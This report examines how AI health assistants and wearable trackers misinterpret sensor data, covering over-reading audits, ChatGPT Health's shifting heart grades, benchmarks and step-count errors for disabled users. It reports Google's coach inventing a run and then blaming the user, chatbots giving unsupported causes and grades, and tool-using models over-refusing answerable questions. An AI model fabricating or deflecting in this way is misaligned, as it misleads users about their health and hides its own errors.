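The audit shows that over-reading is common in the three models it tested, but its figures are a poor guide to today's health assistants because all three models are small and companies now have far more capable ones. It is unclear whether more capable models would over-read more or less. GPT-5 nano, probably the most capable of the three, over-read the most with the open prompt but improved the most with the bounded one.

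The open prompt also included instructions to be honest about uncertainty, separate observations from interpretations where possible, and flag weak evidence. An ordinary question such as "why did I sleep so badly?" includes no such instructions, so the audit may understate over-reading in everyday use.

The scoring is uncertain too. Two of the researchers independently marked the same 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and their scores differed by 0.091 on average, while the bounded prompt lowered scores by only 0.05 to 0.07. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the AI judge, which scored everything else. Random disagreement cancels out over thousands of explanations, so the bounded prompt's effect is probably real. A consistent bias, such as the judge being too lenient towards cautious wording, would remain.

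The checklist also treats the sensor data as accurate. In one published example, the dataset recorded 25.67 hours of sleep on a day flagged for poor sleep. The model tried to explain the poor sleep, and the judge marked it down for giving unsupported causes. Neither the published summary of the answer nor the judge's verdict mentions that the number is impossible.

A more basic objection is that the checklist is too strict. People who ask "why?" want ideas, and a friend who knew about the assignment would surely bring it up. The researchers count even "may suggest stress" as overreach if the data contains no evidence of stress, so a model can get a perfect score by listing numbers the user has already seen. They didn't test whether people find such answers useful. But an assistant can raise the idea without making the claim by asking the student a question the sensors can't answer, such as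 "Did the assignment keep you up?"

### A heart-health grade between F and B

In a Washington Post column published in January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler described giving the newly launched ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, it gave him an F.

Fowler's doctor disagreed. Fowler reports that his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for another fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless". When Fowler questioned the F, ChatGPT apologised, described the grades as a "blunt, heuristic readout" and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question,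 the grade varied between F and B. Anthropic's Claude gave him grades from C to B-minus.

The watch's estimate of maximal oxygen uptake is often too low in fit people, which is a measurement error. ChatGPT over-read the data when it judged his heart by relying heavily on that estimate and on heart-rate variability, even though it had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. It also graded him inconsistently, and across conversations it forgot his age and sex and sometimes left out his blood tests.

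A chatbot that answered C every time could still be wrong, because there is no reference standard for a letter grade based on watch data. Claude's answers varied less, but Fowler found it too uncritical of the same fitness estimate, which it graded D-plus.

OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and promised more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic replied that chatbots' answers naturally vary, and that Claude can offer only general context for health data. Both companies say their products don't diagnose or replace doctors. Fowler asked why, in that case, the chatbots hadn't declined to grade him, since both had refused to estimate when he would die.

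This was one man's data and an early version of the product, which OpenAI has since changed. Fowler also asked for a grade, which encouraged over-reading. He criticized both chatbots for not suggesting a test his doctor ordered for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. But as MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* points out, a man at such low risk may not have needed the test.

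Fowler did find ChatGPT Health useful for plotting his data and for narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. An answer to that question stays within the watch data unless the chatbot also tries to explain the change.

MedCity News also reports a much happier experience. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, has a 27-year-old daughter with a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had rejected the daughter because she also had ulcerative colitis. Given her medical records, ChatGPT Health suggested that she had a slower form of colitis that the trial didn't exclude. It also found a note that everyone had missed on an old tonsil biopsy, recommending a check for autoimmune disease.

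The article doesn't report whether the trial's doctors agreed about the colitis, but a doctor can look up the biopsy note and compare the diagnosis with the trial's rules. The case is weak evidence that assistants can interpret watch data, because it involved written medical records, and watch data rarely includes anything as explicit as a pathologist's note.

### Invented workouts in Google Health

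Most complaints about Google's health coach in 2026 involved invented facts. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) describes an early test in May by Will Sattelberg of 9to5Google. The coach correctly mentioned his previous night's sleep and a workout from the day before, but it also described a five-mile run he had never taken. When he objected, it said it had made up the run, but also suggested he might have forgotten to record it.

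By August many more users were complaining. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* collects reports of 5 a.m. runs that never happened and of a running form analysis from a Fitbit that can't measure form. The app recorded one person's laundry folding as a swim. Another took off their Fitbit for a couple of hours, and the app counted the time as sleep.

These faults probably have different causes. A language model may have made up the runs while writing a summary, and software could catch that by checking each workout in the summary against the exercise log. The laundry error more likely came from misrecognised arm movements, so the log itself would be wrong. The false sleep record came from treating missing data as stillness. A better language model would not fix either of the last two errors if it received the wrong label.

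The coach also over-read everyday activity. A reviewer with asthma complained in Android Authority that it commented on every nap, stroll and flight of stairs. When the reviewer walked uphill, it said their heart rate had risen too quickly. The measurement may have been accurate, but the comment took no account of the hill or the asthma. The reviewer learned to ignore the constant feedback, and so could miss something important if the coach ever reported it.

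StefanieFitbit (2026), a moderator on Fitbit's forum, says in *We listened to your feedback!* that more than 500,000 preview users gave Google feedback before the launch. Google kept changing the app afterwards. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, found it much better by August, but thought the AI remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reports that an August update let people hide the coach.

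In September, TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* described errors in food tracking as well. At the end of November, Stinson (2026) reported in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* that the coach was putting off even committed Fitbit users.

None of this shows how often the coach gets things wrong. Unhappy users are more likely to post, and Google had not answered TechRadar's questions when the August article appeared. Users can also spot a run they didn't take more easily than they can dispute a claim that a poor night "reflects recent stress", so over-reading could be more common than invented workouts and still produce fewer complaints.

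### Calculating the figures first

One remedy is to let ordinary software do the arithmetic and leave the language model only to explain the result. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real people, with up to 500 days of data per person. The models scored from 19.6% to 72.9%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten options. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in the test, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

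Most models were better at interpreting health data than at calculating from it. GPT-5.4 answered 63.5% of the health questions correctly but only 45.0% of those that required calculation. When it could write and run code, its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3%. Adding summary statistics to the prompt barely helped, and replacing the numbers with charts lowered the score considerably.

The benchmark results also suggest one reason models over-read. Some questions asked how closely two measurements moved together in a person's data. Steps and active calories are bound to rise together, so a model can guess the answer without looking at the data. Resting heart rate and stress may or may not rise together, depending on the person. Lee and colleagues compared pairs whose links were equally strong in the data, and GPT-5.4 answered 63% of questions correctly for the predictable pairs but only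 15% for the less predictable ones. It seems to have relied on what is usually true of people instead of checking this person's record. A model that attributes a bad night's sleep to stress may be doing the same. However, there were few questions about the less predictable pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did almost equally well on both kinds.

Every question in WearableQA has a correct answer among the options, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would report that the data is insufficient. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this in November on nine models, including some of the newest. They built a tool in which a language model turns the user's question into a structured request without seeing the data. Tested code then calculates the answer, and the assistant receives a short result with warnings about problems such as missing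 days.

The main test used 100 questions about ten synthetic people, whose data contained deliberate traps such as duplicate step counts. The last row comes from PHIA, an older set of questions:

| Test | Model reads all the data | Code calculates first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all nine models | 83% | 97% |
| Correct answers, GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 100% |
| Correct answers, Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 100% |
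| "Unknown" when the data can't give an answer | 31 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Same answer five times in a row, six open-weight models | 49% | 86% |
| Correct answers to answerable PHIA questions | 56% | 50% |

The tool mainly helped weaker models, since the strongest could already do these calculations. The average gain was 14 points, but it falls to about seven without the runs that hit a length limit and a question about trends that favoured the tool's own rule.

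The approach helps with inconsistency because the code always gives the same result for the same request. It can also prevent some misleading trends, because the tool starts a new personal baseline when someone changes device. This might have stopped a new Apple Watch from looking like a change in Fowler's heart.

In the PHIA results, the tool lowered scores on answerable questions, from 65% to 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 67% to 52% for Claude Fable 5.2. The tool limits how much data it releases, partly to protect privacy, and it sometimes withheld a count needed to answer the question. After the developers changed it, six open-weight models scored 55% on new questions both with and without it.

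Kodathala and colleagues also report that models using the tool refused 84% of the PHIA questions it doesn't support, compared with 48% for models that read all the data. Some of those questions asked for things like a median, which a model with the full data could calculate, but the test would mark its correct answer as wrong. The higher refusal rate therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

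### Admitting that the data can't answer

The results for "unknown" answers are more encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 all answered "unknown" to every question that the data couldn't answer, with or without the tool. But there were only five such questions, and they involved missing days. Three empty days in a table are easy to see, but nothing in a table shows that the reason for a bad night is missing. A model that answers "unknown" when days are missing could still give an unsupported reason for a bad night.

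Weaker models sometimes ignored even a clear warning. In one test, the tool returned 29,680 steps for four of seven days, with a note that the true total was unknown. Llama 3.3 still gave 29,680 as the week's total.

Separating observations from interpretations seems to do little on its own, although it is a popular suggestion. Both prompts in the student audit asked for it, but in one published example GPT-5 nano separated the two and then filled the interpretation part with causes that the data didn't support, scoring 0.375. The researchers propose, but haven't tested, a fuller layout that would show what the sensors observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggested and what nobody could conclude from it. The last part might help most, since it would force the assistant to state the limits of the data.

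Refusing to grade would have prevented the F, and the chatbots' refusal to predict Fowler's death shows that companies can set such limits. None of these tests measured how well refusal works for grades. A blanket refusal also wouldn't help someone whose data showed a real problem. A better response would decline to give a grade, describe any lasting change along with ordinary explanations such as a new watch, and suggest a blood pressure check or another test that could show whether something is wrong. Too much caution can also leave answerable questions unanswered. In the AskWearables test, models with the tool wrongly answered "unknown" to 11 of 756 answerable questions, compared with two when they read all the data.

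The person wearing the watch often knows what the sensors missed, so an assistant should also let people correct it, as the audit recommends. A correction is useful only if the assistant acts on it. According to TechRadar, Google's coach kept asking some users how their cruise was going after they had told it they hadn't left yet.

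## Measurement errors for disabled users

Even a careful health assistant will mislead its user if the step count it receives is wrong. Step counts are often wrong for disabled people because companies developed most trackers for people who walk at an ordinary pace and swing both arms. This is a form of disability bias, which is systematic error or disadvantage caused by designing, testing or calibrating a system around non-disabled people.

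### How a step counter misses a step

A step counter searches the accelerometer readings for the regular peaks of ordinary walking. It ignores small ones, since otherwise stirring a cup of tea would count as a walk. Kressler, Koeplin-Day and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and precision of consumer-level activity monitors for stroke detection*, explain that makers set this threshold to suit walking. (The "strokes" in their title are pushes on a wheelchair's wheels.)

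Slow steps produce lower peaks in the acceleration signal, which may not reach the threshold for counting a step. Hands that grip a walker hardly swing, and a tremor can add peaks that aren't steps. Some devices also ignore short bursts of movement. Holubová, Malá and colleagues write in *The Accuracy of Commercially Available Fitness Trackers in Patients after Stroke* (2022) that the activPAL, a research monitor, detects only activity that lasts more than ten seconds. It could therefore miss a trip across the kitchen. They also note that Fitbit has not published its step-counting method, so outsiders can't easily predict whose steps it will miscount.

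### Slow walking, walkers and canes

Slow walking can cause large step-counting errors even in healthy people. Bianchini, Caliò and colleagues (2022), in *Step-Counting Accuracy of a Commercial Smartwatch in Mild-to-Moderate PD Patients*, asked 47 healthy people to walk for six minutes with a Garmin tracker on each wrist while an observer counted their steps. The trackers were accurate at a natural pace of about 5.2 km/h, but at about 3.1 km/h the error exceeded the limit the researchers had set. Many disabled people walk far more slowly. Holubová and colleagues cite an average of 1.2 km/h for older people with a walking disorder, and earlier research in which trackers missed more than half of all steps at speeds below 1.8 km/h.

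Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026), in *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, tested speed and walking aids separately. They asked 42 people aged 51 to 80 to walk with an Apple Watch Series 8 on the wrist and an Omron pedometer at the waist, and a physiotherapist counted the steps. These were the average errors:

| Condition | Apple Watch (wrist) | Pedometer (waist) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | +1.9% | +4.4% |
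| Oxygen trolley | +0.1% | +5.3% |
| Forearm crutch | −9.5% | +2.2% |
| Rolling walker | −36.4% | +4.3% |
| Treadmill, 3.2 km/h | −0.1% | +3.9% |
| Treadmill, 1.6 km/h | −16.3% | −44.8% |

The paper recommends waist-mounted devices for people who use walking aids. That fits the walker results, but the pedometer missed almost half the steps on the slowest treadmill setting. The participants could walk independently and used each aid only for the test, and they took more than 100 steps a minute with the rolling walker. Someone who depends on a walker may well move slowly, and the study didn't test slow walking with a walker.

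The results for actual patients are worse. *Commercially available activity monitors such as the fitbit charge and apple watch* (Kooner, Baskaran and colleagues, 2024) followed 23 people through knee replacement surgery. In the first three days after the operation, the patients walked about 25 steps with a walker. On average, the Apple Watch recorded 2.2 of them and the Fitbit 0.9. Six weeks later, when the patients used a cane, the Apple Watch averaged 45 steps and the Fitbit 54, compared with a true count of 51. Both devices were close again at six months, when nobody needed an aid. A surgeon who followed these patients' step counts remotely would see a sudden improvement when they swapped the walker for a cane, even if they walked no more.

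A Fitbit can count the steps of someone using a walker if it isn't worn on the wrist. In *The Effect of Assistive Devices on the Accuracy of Fitbits* (Jaworski, Makowski and colleagues, 2025), 11 healthy adults walked a 50-metre course wearing six Fitbits each. With a two-wheeled walker, the devices on the hips and ankles had an average error of 1.5%. The average for all six positions was 31.2%, which the paper's summary mistakenly gives as the error for the wrists. The wrist devices missed nearly every step, 82 on one side and 88 on the other. The paper lists a total of only 74 steps for the walker trial and 89 for the cane trial, but it has probably swapped the two.

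The accuracy of step counts also depends on the type of walker. *Accelerometers can correctly count orthopaedic patients' early post‐operative steps* reports an error of about 1% for a Fitbit with a walking frame and 42% with a rolling walker. Users have to lift a frame without wheels to move it forward, which may move their arms enough for the sensor to count steps.

### When one side moves differently

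A stroke often weakens one side of the body, so the choice of wrist or ankle can decide whether the count is usable. Holubová and colleagues gave 24 stroke survivors five Fitbits each, for both wrists, both lower legs and the waist, and counted their steps along a 70-metre corridor. The best position depended on the walking aid:

- Without an aid, the waist was best, and its error never exceeded 1.4%.
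- With a stick, the stronger leg was best. A Fitbit at the waist missed up to 70% of steps, probably because the body moved unevenly. The weaker arm gave better results than the arm that held the stick.
- With a rolling walker, the weaker leg was best. The Fitbit on the weaker arm recorded no steps at all in 12 of 18 walks, and the one on the stronger arm recorded none in 15.

Each group had only 14 to 18 walks, so the exact ranking could change in a larger study. The researchers also excluded every walk slower than 2 km/h, which removed the people whose steps the trackers would probably have counted least accurately. A tracker worn on a weak arm may count no steps if the arm is in a sling, or too many if it spasms.

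Parkinson's disease also tends to affect one side more than the other. Bianchini and colleagues tested the same Garmin on 47 patients and found that it counted too many steps. The error was largest when patients wore it on the more affected wrist and had not yet taken their morning dose of levodopa, a drug that eases the symptoms. A person's count might therefore become more accurate as the drug takes effect and less accurate as it wears off. Tremor is a plausible cause of the extra steps, but the error didn't correlate with any of the clinical scores. Two earlier studies found wrist trackers accurate in people with Parkinson's disease. One didn't report which wrist people used or whether they had taken their medication, and nearly half the patients in the other were at the earliest stage.

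A person's walking rhythm may predict the accuracy of a wearable's step count better than their diagnosis does. *Accuracy of Step Count Estimations in Parkinson's Disease Can Be Predicted* reports errors below 3% from a wrist sensor when the person's walking rhythm was close to normal. The people with larger errors had more severe disease and walked much less.

### Spinal cord injury and amputation

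Hug, Spingler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the relationship of clinical walking tests*, followed 116 people with a stroke or spinal cord injury for eight months after they left hospital. The paper reports that its sensor underestimated walking distance by about 15% in people with a spinal cord injury. This figure comes from a separate test on an indoor course of 188 or 250 metres, not from the eight months of tracking.

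Only five people in that test had a spinal cord injury. A sensor on the foot underestimated their walking distance by 14.6% on average, compared with 9.5% for non-disabled people and 8.6% for stroke survivors. The five walked at about 2 km/h, which probably explains much of the difference. Errors were larger on the shorter course. Most walks at home are shorter still, so the sensor may be less accurate, but the researchers didn't test it at home.

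Wrist trackers can work for someone with an artificial leg, at least during fast walking. Smith and Guerra (2021), in *Quantifying Step Count and Oxygen Consumption with Portable Technology*, asked 35 people with leg amputations to walk as quickly as they could for two minutes. A Garmin on the wrist and a research device called StepWatch on the ankle had the smallest errors of the five monitors each person wore.

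Daily life includes much more slow and interrupted walking. For *Comparison of daily step count* (2024), Leister, Burke and colleagues therefore had 79 adults with a below-knee amputation wear a Fitbit and an activPAL at home for a week. This test is more realistic, but it has no true step count to compare the devices against. Bianchini and colleagues cite research in which the activPAL itself missed steps, so a disagreement between the two devices wouldn't show which was wrong.

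### Counting pushes instead of steps

Ordinary step counters pick up some of the rhythmic wrist movement people make when pushing a manual wheelchair. Kressler and colleagues asked 30 non-disabled people wearing a Garmin, a Fitbit and a Jawbone to push themselves in a wheelchair on rollers, in time with a metronome. The researchers counted two recorded steps as one push. The average error was at least 46% for every tracker at 30 pushes a minute, but only 3% to 6% at 60. Experienced wheelchair users average about 53 pushes a minute over open ground, so the count is likely to be least accurate when they move slowly around a room.

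In 2016, Apple added a wheelchair mode to its watch that counts pushes. It recognises common ways of pushing and the downward angle of the wrist, according to *Investigating the Accuracy of Wheelchair Push Counts Measured by Fitness Watches* (Byrne, Lynch and colleagues, 2023). This systematic review of seven studies concludes that the Apple Watch was the most accurate device. At the other extreme, a Fitbit Flex 2 had an average error of 148%. Part of that error may come from how movements are counted, since a tracker that records two steps per push would be wrong by 100% even if it detected every push.

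The review's evidence is limited. Doherty and colleagues rated the review low quality and noted that all the testing took place in controlled settings. More than half of the participants in the review's table of studies were non-disabled people who sat in a wheelchair for the experiment.

One of the better studies in the review tested wheelchair users themselves. Benning, Knaup and Rupp (2021), in *Measurement Performance of Activity Measurements with Newer Generation of Apple Watch*, recruited 15 people at a German hospital who had injured their spinal cords within the past year. The participants steered their own wheelchairs around curves and figures of eight in a gym while an observer counted the pushes. The Apple Watch Series 4's push count had an average error of 9.2%, compared with 20.6% for the Series 1 in an earlier study on a similar course.

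The Series 4 almost always overcounted pushes, by an average of 12 for a true count of 138. It tended to overcount more for people who needed more pushes to finish the course. In the researchers' experience, these people have more severe impairments, so the watch would exaggerate their activity the most.

Another study in the review found that the Series 1 undercounted pushes, recording 882 on average for a true count of 985. Benning and colleagues suggest that the two studies defined a push differently. Their study counted only forward pushes by the arm with the watch, while the other study included backward pushes and may have included some by the opposite arm. Comparing push counts between studies therefore requires checking how each one defined a push.

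### Where wheelchair users carry their phones

Phones count steps too, and developers usually test them in a trouser pocket or somewhere else near the waist. Li and Carrington (2026), in *Not Just Pockets*, surveyed 91 US wheelchair users about where they carry theirs. Each person could choose up to three places. The table leaves out six people who used both kinds of chair:

| Place | Power wheelchair (51 people) | Manual wheelchair (34 people) |
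|---|---|---|
| Bag on the wheelchair | 37% | 29% |
| On the lap or between the legs | 22% | 38% |
| Holder on the wheelchair | 33% | 3% |
| Trouser pocket | 14% | 29% |
| Pocket on the upper body | 4% | 24% |
| Under the legs | 0% | 24% |

Interviews with another 15 wheelchair users help explain these choices. People first considered what they could reach. One woman couldn't lift her arms, so she kept her phone in a holder near the joystick. Power chairs have more places to attach a holder, but their motors and batteries can take up the space under the seat where many manual wheelchair users hang a bag. One man had kept his phone in an underseat pouch for 19 years, through six wheelchairs.

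People chose among the places they could reach by weighing convenience against the risk of dropping, breaking or losing the phone. Many kept it on their lap indoors and moved it somewhere safer for kerbs, rain or crowds. A companion who could pick it up made the lap less risky, and a smartwatch made it easier to leave the phone in a bag. The same phone may therefore record the movement of a person's body at some times and of the wheelchair's frame at others. In a bag on the chair, it would move whether the user, a motor or someone else was propelling the chair.

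Li and Carrington then tested sensors in some of these places. Li, who doesn't use a wheelchair, was the only test subject, so the results are demonstrations, not estimates of accuracy. Four phones recorded 12 minutes of walking and 12 minutes in a manual wheelchair. A program trained on the walking data to recognise where a phone was placed was right only 27.9% of the time on the wheelchair data, close to the 25% expected from guessing at random among four places. It did much better after training on both kinds of data, but the test data still came from the same person.

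During the same wheelchair movements, recordings from devices in different positions were almost uncorrelated (average correlations between −0.04 and 0.18), possibly in part because the phones faced different ways. The other demonstrations were more encouraging. Phones in a pocket and under the legs recorded each push at the same moment as a watch, and a phone on the frame recorded different vibration patterns on polished concrete and rough asphalt.

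### Calories, fitness, falls and predictions

Push counts may have become more accurate, but calorie estimates have not improved as much. Danielsson, Vergeer and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of the Apple Watch Series 4 and Fitbit Versa*, calculated energy use from the breath of 20 wheelchair users and 20 non-disabled people as they pushed wheelchairs on a treadmill. The Apple Watch, in wheelchair mode, underestimated energy use, with an average error of 27% or 29% for the wheelchair users (the paper prints both figures). The Fitbit had no wheelchair mode, so the researchers set it to treadmill running. It overestimated energy use, with an average error of 74%.

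If someone burned 300 calories, errors of that size would make the Apple Watch show about 215 and the Fitbit about 520. The Apple Watch was about as inaccurate for the non-disabled participants, so it seems to measure wheelchair pushing poorly whether or not the user is disabled. An earlier study found a similar error for the Series 1.

In the interviews for *Experiences of Wheelchair Users With Spinal Cord Injury With Self-Tracking*, wheelchair users distrusted the calorie figures and watched other numbers instead. One checked his distance and speed in an app, and another made sure he trained more often after a week with only one session.

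Heart-rate zones can also be wrong for disabled users, because many devices rate effort as a share of a maximum heart rate estimated from age. *A randomized comparative effectiveness trial to evaluate two programs* used a general formula for people with spinal cord injuries, which gave maximums 5% to 15% higher than a formula for people with low paraplegia, a paralysis that mainly affects the legs. If someone's true maximum is 160 beats a minute but the formula gives 176, a zone set to start at 70% of the maximum will start at 123 instead of 112, and a workout at 118 will count as too easy.

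Fitness estimates also depend on movement data. The Apple Watch's cardio fitness score uses outdoor walks and runs, so it has no data for a person who never walks outdoors. If a device underestimates a slow walker's distance, it will also underestimate their speed, and the same heart rate at a lower speed looks like poorer fitness.

There is much less evidence on falls. Li and Carrington cite research showing that fall detection depends on where the sensor is, but they didn't test it. Two errors seem likely. A phone that slides off someone's lap may register as a fall because it drops suddenly and then lies still. A phone in a holder may miss a real fall because it may barely move when its owner falls out of the chair. A watch avoids both problems because it stays on the body, but like other fall detectors it may not detect someone sliding down slowly.

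Models that predict illness from step counts, such as StepFM, inherit these errors. If a wrist sensor recorded almost no steps for a woman who spent the afternoon walking with a rolling walker, the model could not distinguish her from someone who spent it in bed.

### What the fixes have achieved

Wheelchair modes have made the most difference to ordinary users because they need no extra equipment. Apple's mode also replaces reminders to stand with reminders to roll. But push counts don't help people who use only power chairs, who made up more than half of Li and Carrington's survey group. The calorie results show that a company can fix one measure for wheelchair users and leave another badly wrong.

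**Wheel-mounted sensors** are the most accurate way to measure distance. When Hug and colleagues taped their sensor to the wheel of a manual chair, its average error was 1.5%. These sensors can't measure the user's effort, though, because a wheel turns the same way whoever pushes the chair. They also suit full-time wheelchair users better than people who walk for part of the day. Hug's sensor couldn't reliably tell walking from wheeling when it was on the shoe, so someone had to move it by hand between the shoe and the wheel.

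Combining sensors might correct some of these errors. *Wearable-Enhanced mHealth Intervention to Promote Physical Activity in Manual Wheelchair Users* describes WheelFit, an app that uses a smartwatch, a wheelchair sensor and algorithms for people with spinal cord injuries. Its trial looked at whether people could and would use the system. *A preliminary model for estimating mass-specific oxygen uptake during manual wheelchair propulsion* presents an early model that estimates energy use from heart rate and the mechanical power of each push.

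For people who walk, moving the tracker from the wrist to the ankle or hip is simple and can turn a useless step count into a good one. The stroke results show that they may first need a short test to find the best position for the tracker, and Fitbit didn't supply an ankle strap. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* found that insole sensors were the most accurate for slow walkers, while wrist devices often recorded nothing.

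**Personal calibration** adjusts the device to one person's movements. It reduced the Apple Watch's push-count error from 22.8% to 13.9% in an earlier experiment by Benning's team with 20 non-disabled people. Kooner and colleagues report that the StepWatch, which staff can adjust to a patient's gait, was 98.6% accurate for people who had had a stroke, though they consider it impractical outside research. Calibration takes time and may need repeating when a person's walking aid or condition changes.

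**Recruiting disabled participants** should help with all of these, since testing on non-disabled people can make a device look worse or better than it is for disabled users. The Series 4's push-count error was 13.9% with inexperienced volunteers, even after calibration, but 9.2% with wheelchair users. The Fitbit's calorie error was 45% with non-disabled people and 74% with wheelchair users.

Progress on recruitment is slow. *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable sensors in neurorehabilitation*, a 2026 review, found only five studies of spinal cord injury. Finding participants online is also difficult. Li and Carrington received 693 survey responses and discarded all but 91, mostly because they appeared to be bot-generated, duplicated or otherwise unreliable.

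If developers publish only an overall average, it can hide large errors for the few disabled people in the test group. If 2% of a test group used rolling walkers and the watch missed 90% of their steps, the group's average error would rise by less than two percentage points. Li and Carrington recommend that developers record where each person carries their phone and report accuracy separately for each place. Developers could do the same for walking aids and walking speeds, so that a buyer with a rolling walker could look up the error that applies to them.

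## When a disabled person's normal is read as illness or decline

Even an accurate step count can mislead, because software has to compare it with something to label the day high or low. If the comparison group is people who walk without difficulty, a disabled person's ordinary day can look like the start of an illness.

### Unusual compared with whom?

Whether an app uses a population norm or a personal baseline, it often scores a day by calculating a z-score:

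z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much values vary around the mean. A day with a z-score of −1 is one standard deviation below the mean.

In an invented example, a woman with a long-term illness averages 3,000 steps a day, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The comparison group averages 7,000, with a standard deviation of 2,500, and her app flags any day that scores −1 or lower. Her numbers are realistic. In *Relationship between post-COVID-19 symptoms and daily physical activity*, 18 people with lasting symptoms averaged 4,067 steps a day.

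| Her day | Score against the population norm | Score against her own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 steps (good day) | −0.96 | +1.07 |
| 3,000 steps (ordinary day) | −1.6, flagged | 0 |
| 1,200 steps (low day) | −2.3, flagged | −1.2, flagged |

Under the population norm, she gets a flag on any day she walks 4,500 steps or fewer. That threshold is one standard deviation above her own average, so if her daily totals roughly follow a bell curve, she gets a flag about five days in six. She already knows that she walks less than most people, so the flags give her no new information, and she will probably learn to ignore them.

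Comparing her with her own baseline removes most of these flags, but some still appear when nothing is wrong. If daily readings follow a bell curve, about 16% fall at least one standard deviation below the mean, so a threshold set there would flag someone in stable health about 58 days a year. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* used this threshold to pick the unusual days that language models had to explain, so some of those days may have been ordinary variation.

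A stricter threshold of −2 would reduce the false flags to about eight a year for most people. For this woman, though, −2 works out at zero steps because her average is low and her daily count varies so much. She could spend the day in bed, apart from two walks to the bathroom, and not get a flag.

### A baseline that falls with the person

Many systems use a rolling baseline, recalculated from recent days. This lets them adapt when someone changes jobs or recovers from an operation, but it can hide a slow decline.

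Suppose the woman's average falls by 100 steps a month for a year, from 3,000 to 1,800. A baseline built from the previous 28 days lags about two weeks behind, so it is never more than about 50 steps above her current average, and a typical day scores about −0.03 all year. The app flags her hardly more often than before, even though she now walks 40% less. The population norm doesn't help much either, because it was already flagging her on most days.

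A fixed baseline from the start of the year would show the change more clearly. By December, a typical day would score −0.8, which is not low enough to be flagged, but the share of flagged days would have risen from 16% to 42%. Comparing whole months would make the change clearer still, because good and bad days partly cancel out.

Fixed baselines have the opposite problem when someone's body changes permanently. A person who loses a leg would be flagged every day because their readings no longer match the old baseline. An app could keep both baselines and let the user decide when to reset the fixed one, since sensor data can't show whether a drop is a new normal or something to investigate.

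### When doing less is the plan

Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is a long-term illness whose main feature is post-exertional malaise. According to *Chronotropic Intolerance*, this malaise is a set of disabling symptoms that follow physical, mental or emotional over-exertion. Some people with long Covid have it too. Many patients manage it by pacing, or limiting their activity to avoid setting off the symptoms.

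The 1,200-step day could therefore be a relapse, or a rest day the woman planned before a wedding on Saturday. Either way, the z-score is −1.2. If she walks 6,000 steps at the wedding, she scores +2 against her own baseline and a typical fitness app will congratulate her, although that day might be more worrying than the 1,200-step day.

Sarah Homewood, a computer scientist who developed long Covid after an infection in 2020, used her Fitbit to limit her activity rather than increase it. When it prompted her to keep going towards a new distance goal, she took that as her cue to sit down, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Long-COVID sufferers are conserving strength with a "hack" of their fitness tech*. A year later, while she was recovering, the watch notified her that she had broken her record for steps in a day. She had an anxiety attack because she feared the exertion would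 make her ill again.

She then interviewed 21 other people with long Covid for *The Unanticipated Use of Fitness Tracking Technologies During Post-COVID Syndrome* (2024). Some decided whether to go shopping by checking how many steps they had already taken. Tracking commonly gave people a greater sense of control and data to show their doctors, though some doctors rejected the data outright. It also caused anxiety. One woman found visits to a float tank deeply relaxing, but stopped going after her tracker showed elevated stress there. She may have been right to trust the reading, but a raised "stress" score can have causes other than distress.

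A goal that rises each time the user meets it also resembles graded exercise therapy, which set a baseline of activity for people with ME/CFS and then raised it in fixed steps. The review *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* reports that critics blamed the therapy for harming patients, and that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence dropped it from its guidelines in October 2021. A watch maker that raises all its customers' goals this way will sometimes do so for people with ME/CFS.

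Some products now aim to help users limit their activity rather than increase it. In *Visible Health helped me learn how to manage my chronic illness*, a Fit&Well writer describes getting repeated notifications to move more when her body needed the opposite. She switched to Visible, an app with an armband that, according to Visible's *Long Covid*, warns users when they are heading towards over-exertion.

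There is little evidence yet that such tools improve health. Visible reports that users in its survey felt more in control and had fewer flare-ups, but people who find an app useless tend to stop using it, so they may never see the survey. Visible also describes a small trial in which 66% of participants were still using a heart-rate monitor after six months, which shows they were willing to use it but doesn't show that it worked. *A scoping review of ‘Pacing’ for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* found that many patients are ahead of the research and have to rely on trial and error. The charity Action for ME warns in *Monitoring ME* that a wearable can help people limit their activity when they need to, but can also add to their fear and weaken their confidence in their own judgement.

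### Conditions that come and go

A personal baseline works best for someone whose days cluster around one level, and with many conditions they don't. A man with relapsing symptoms might walk about 5,000 steps a day in good weeks and 1,000 in bad ones, spending half his time in each. His mean is 3,000 and his standard deviation is at least 2,000. A typical bad day scores about −1, right at the threshold, so trivial differences decide which bad days the app flags. A day of 3,000 steps scores zero, as if it were typical, although he hardly ever has one.

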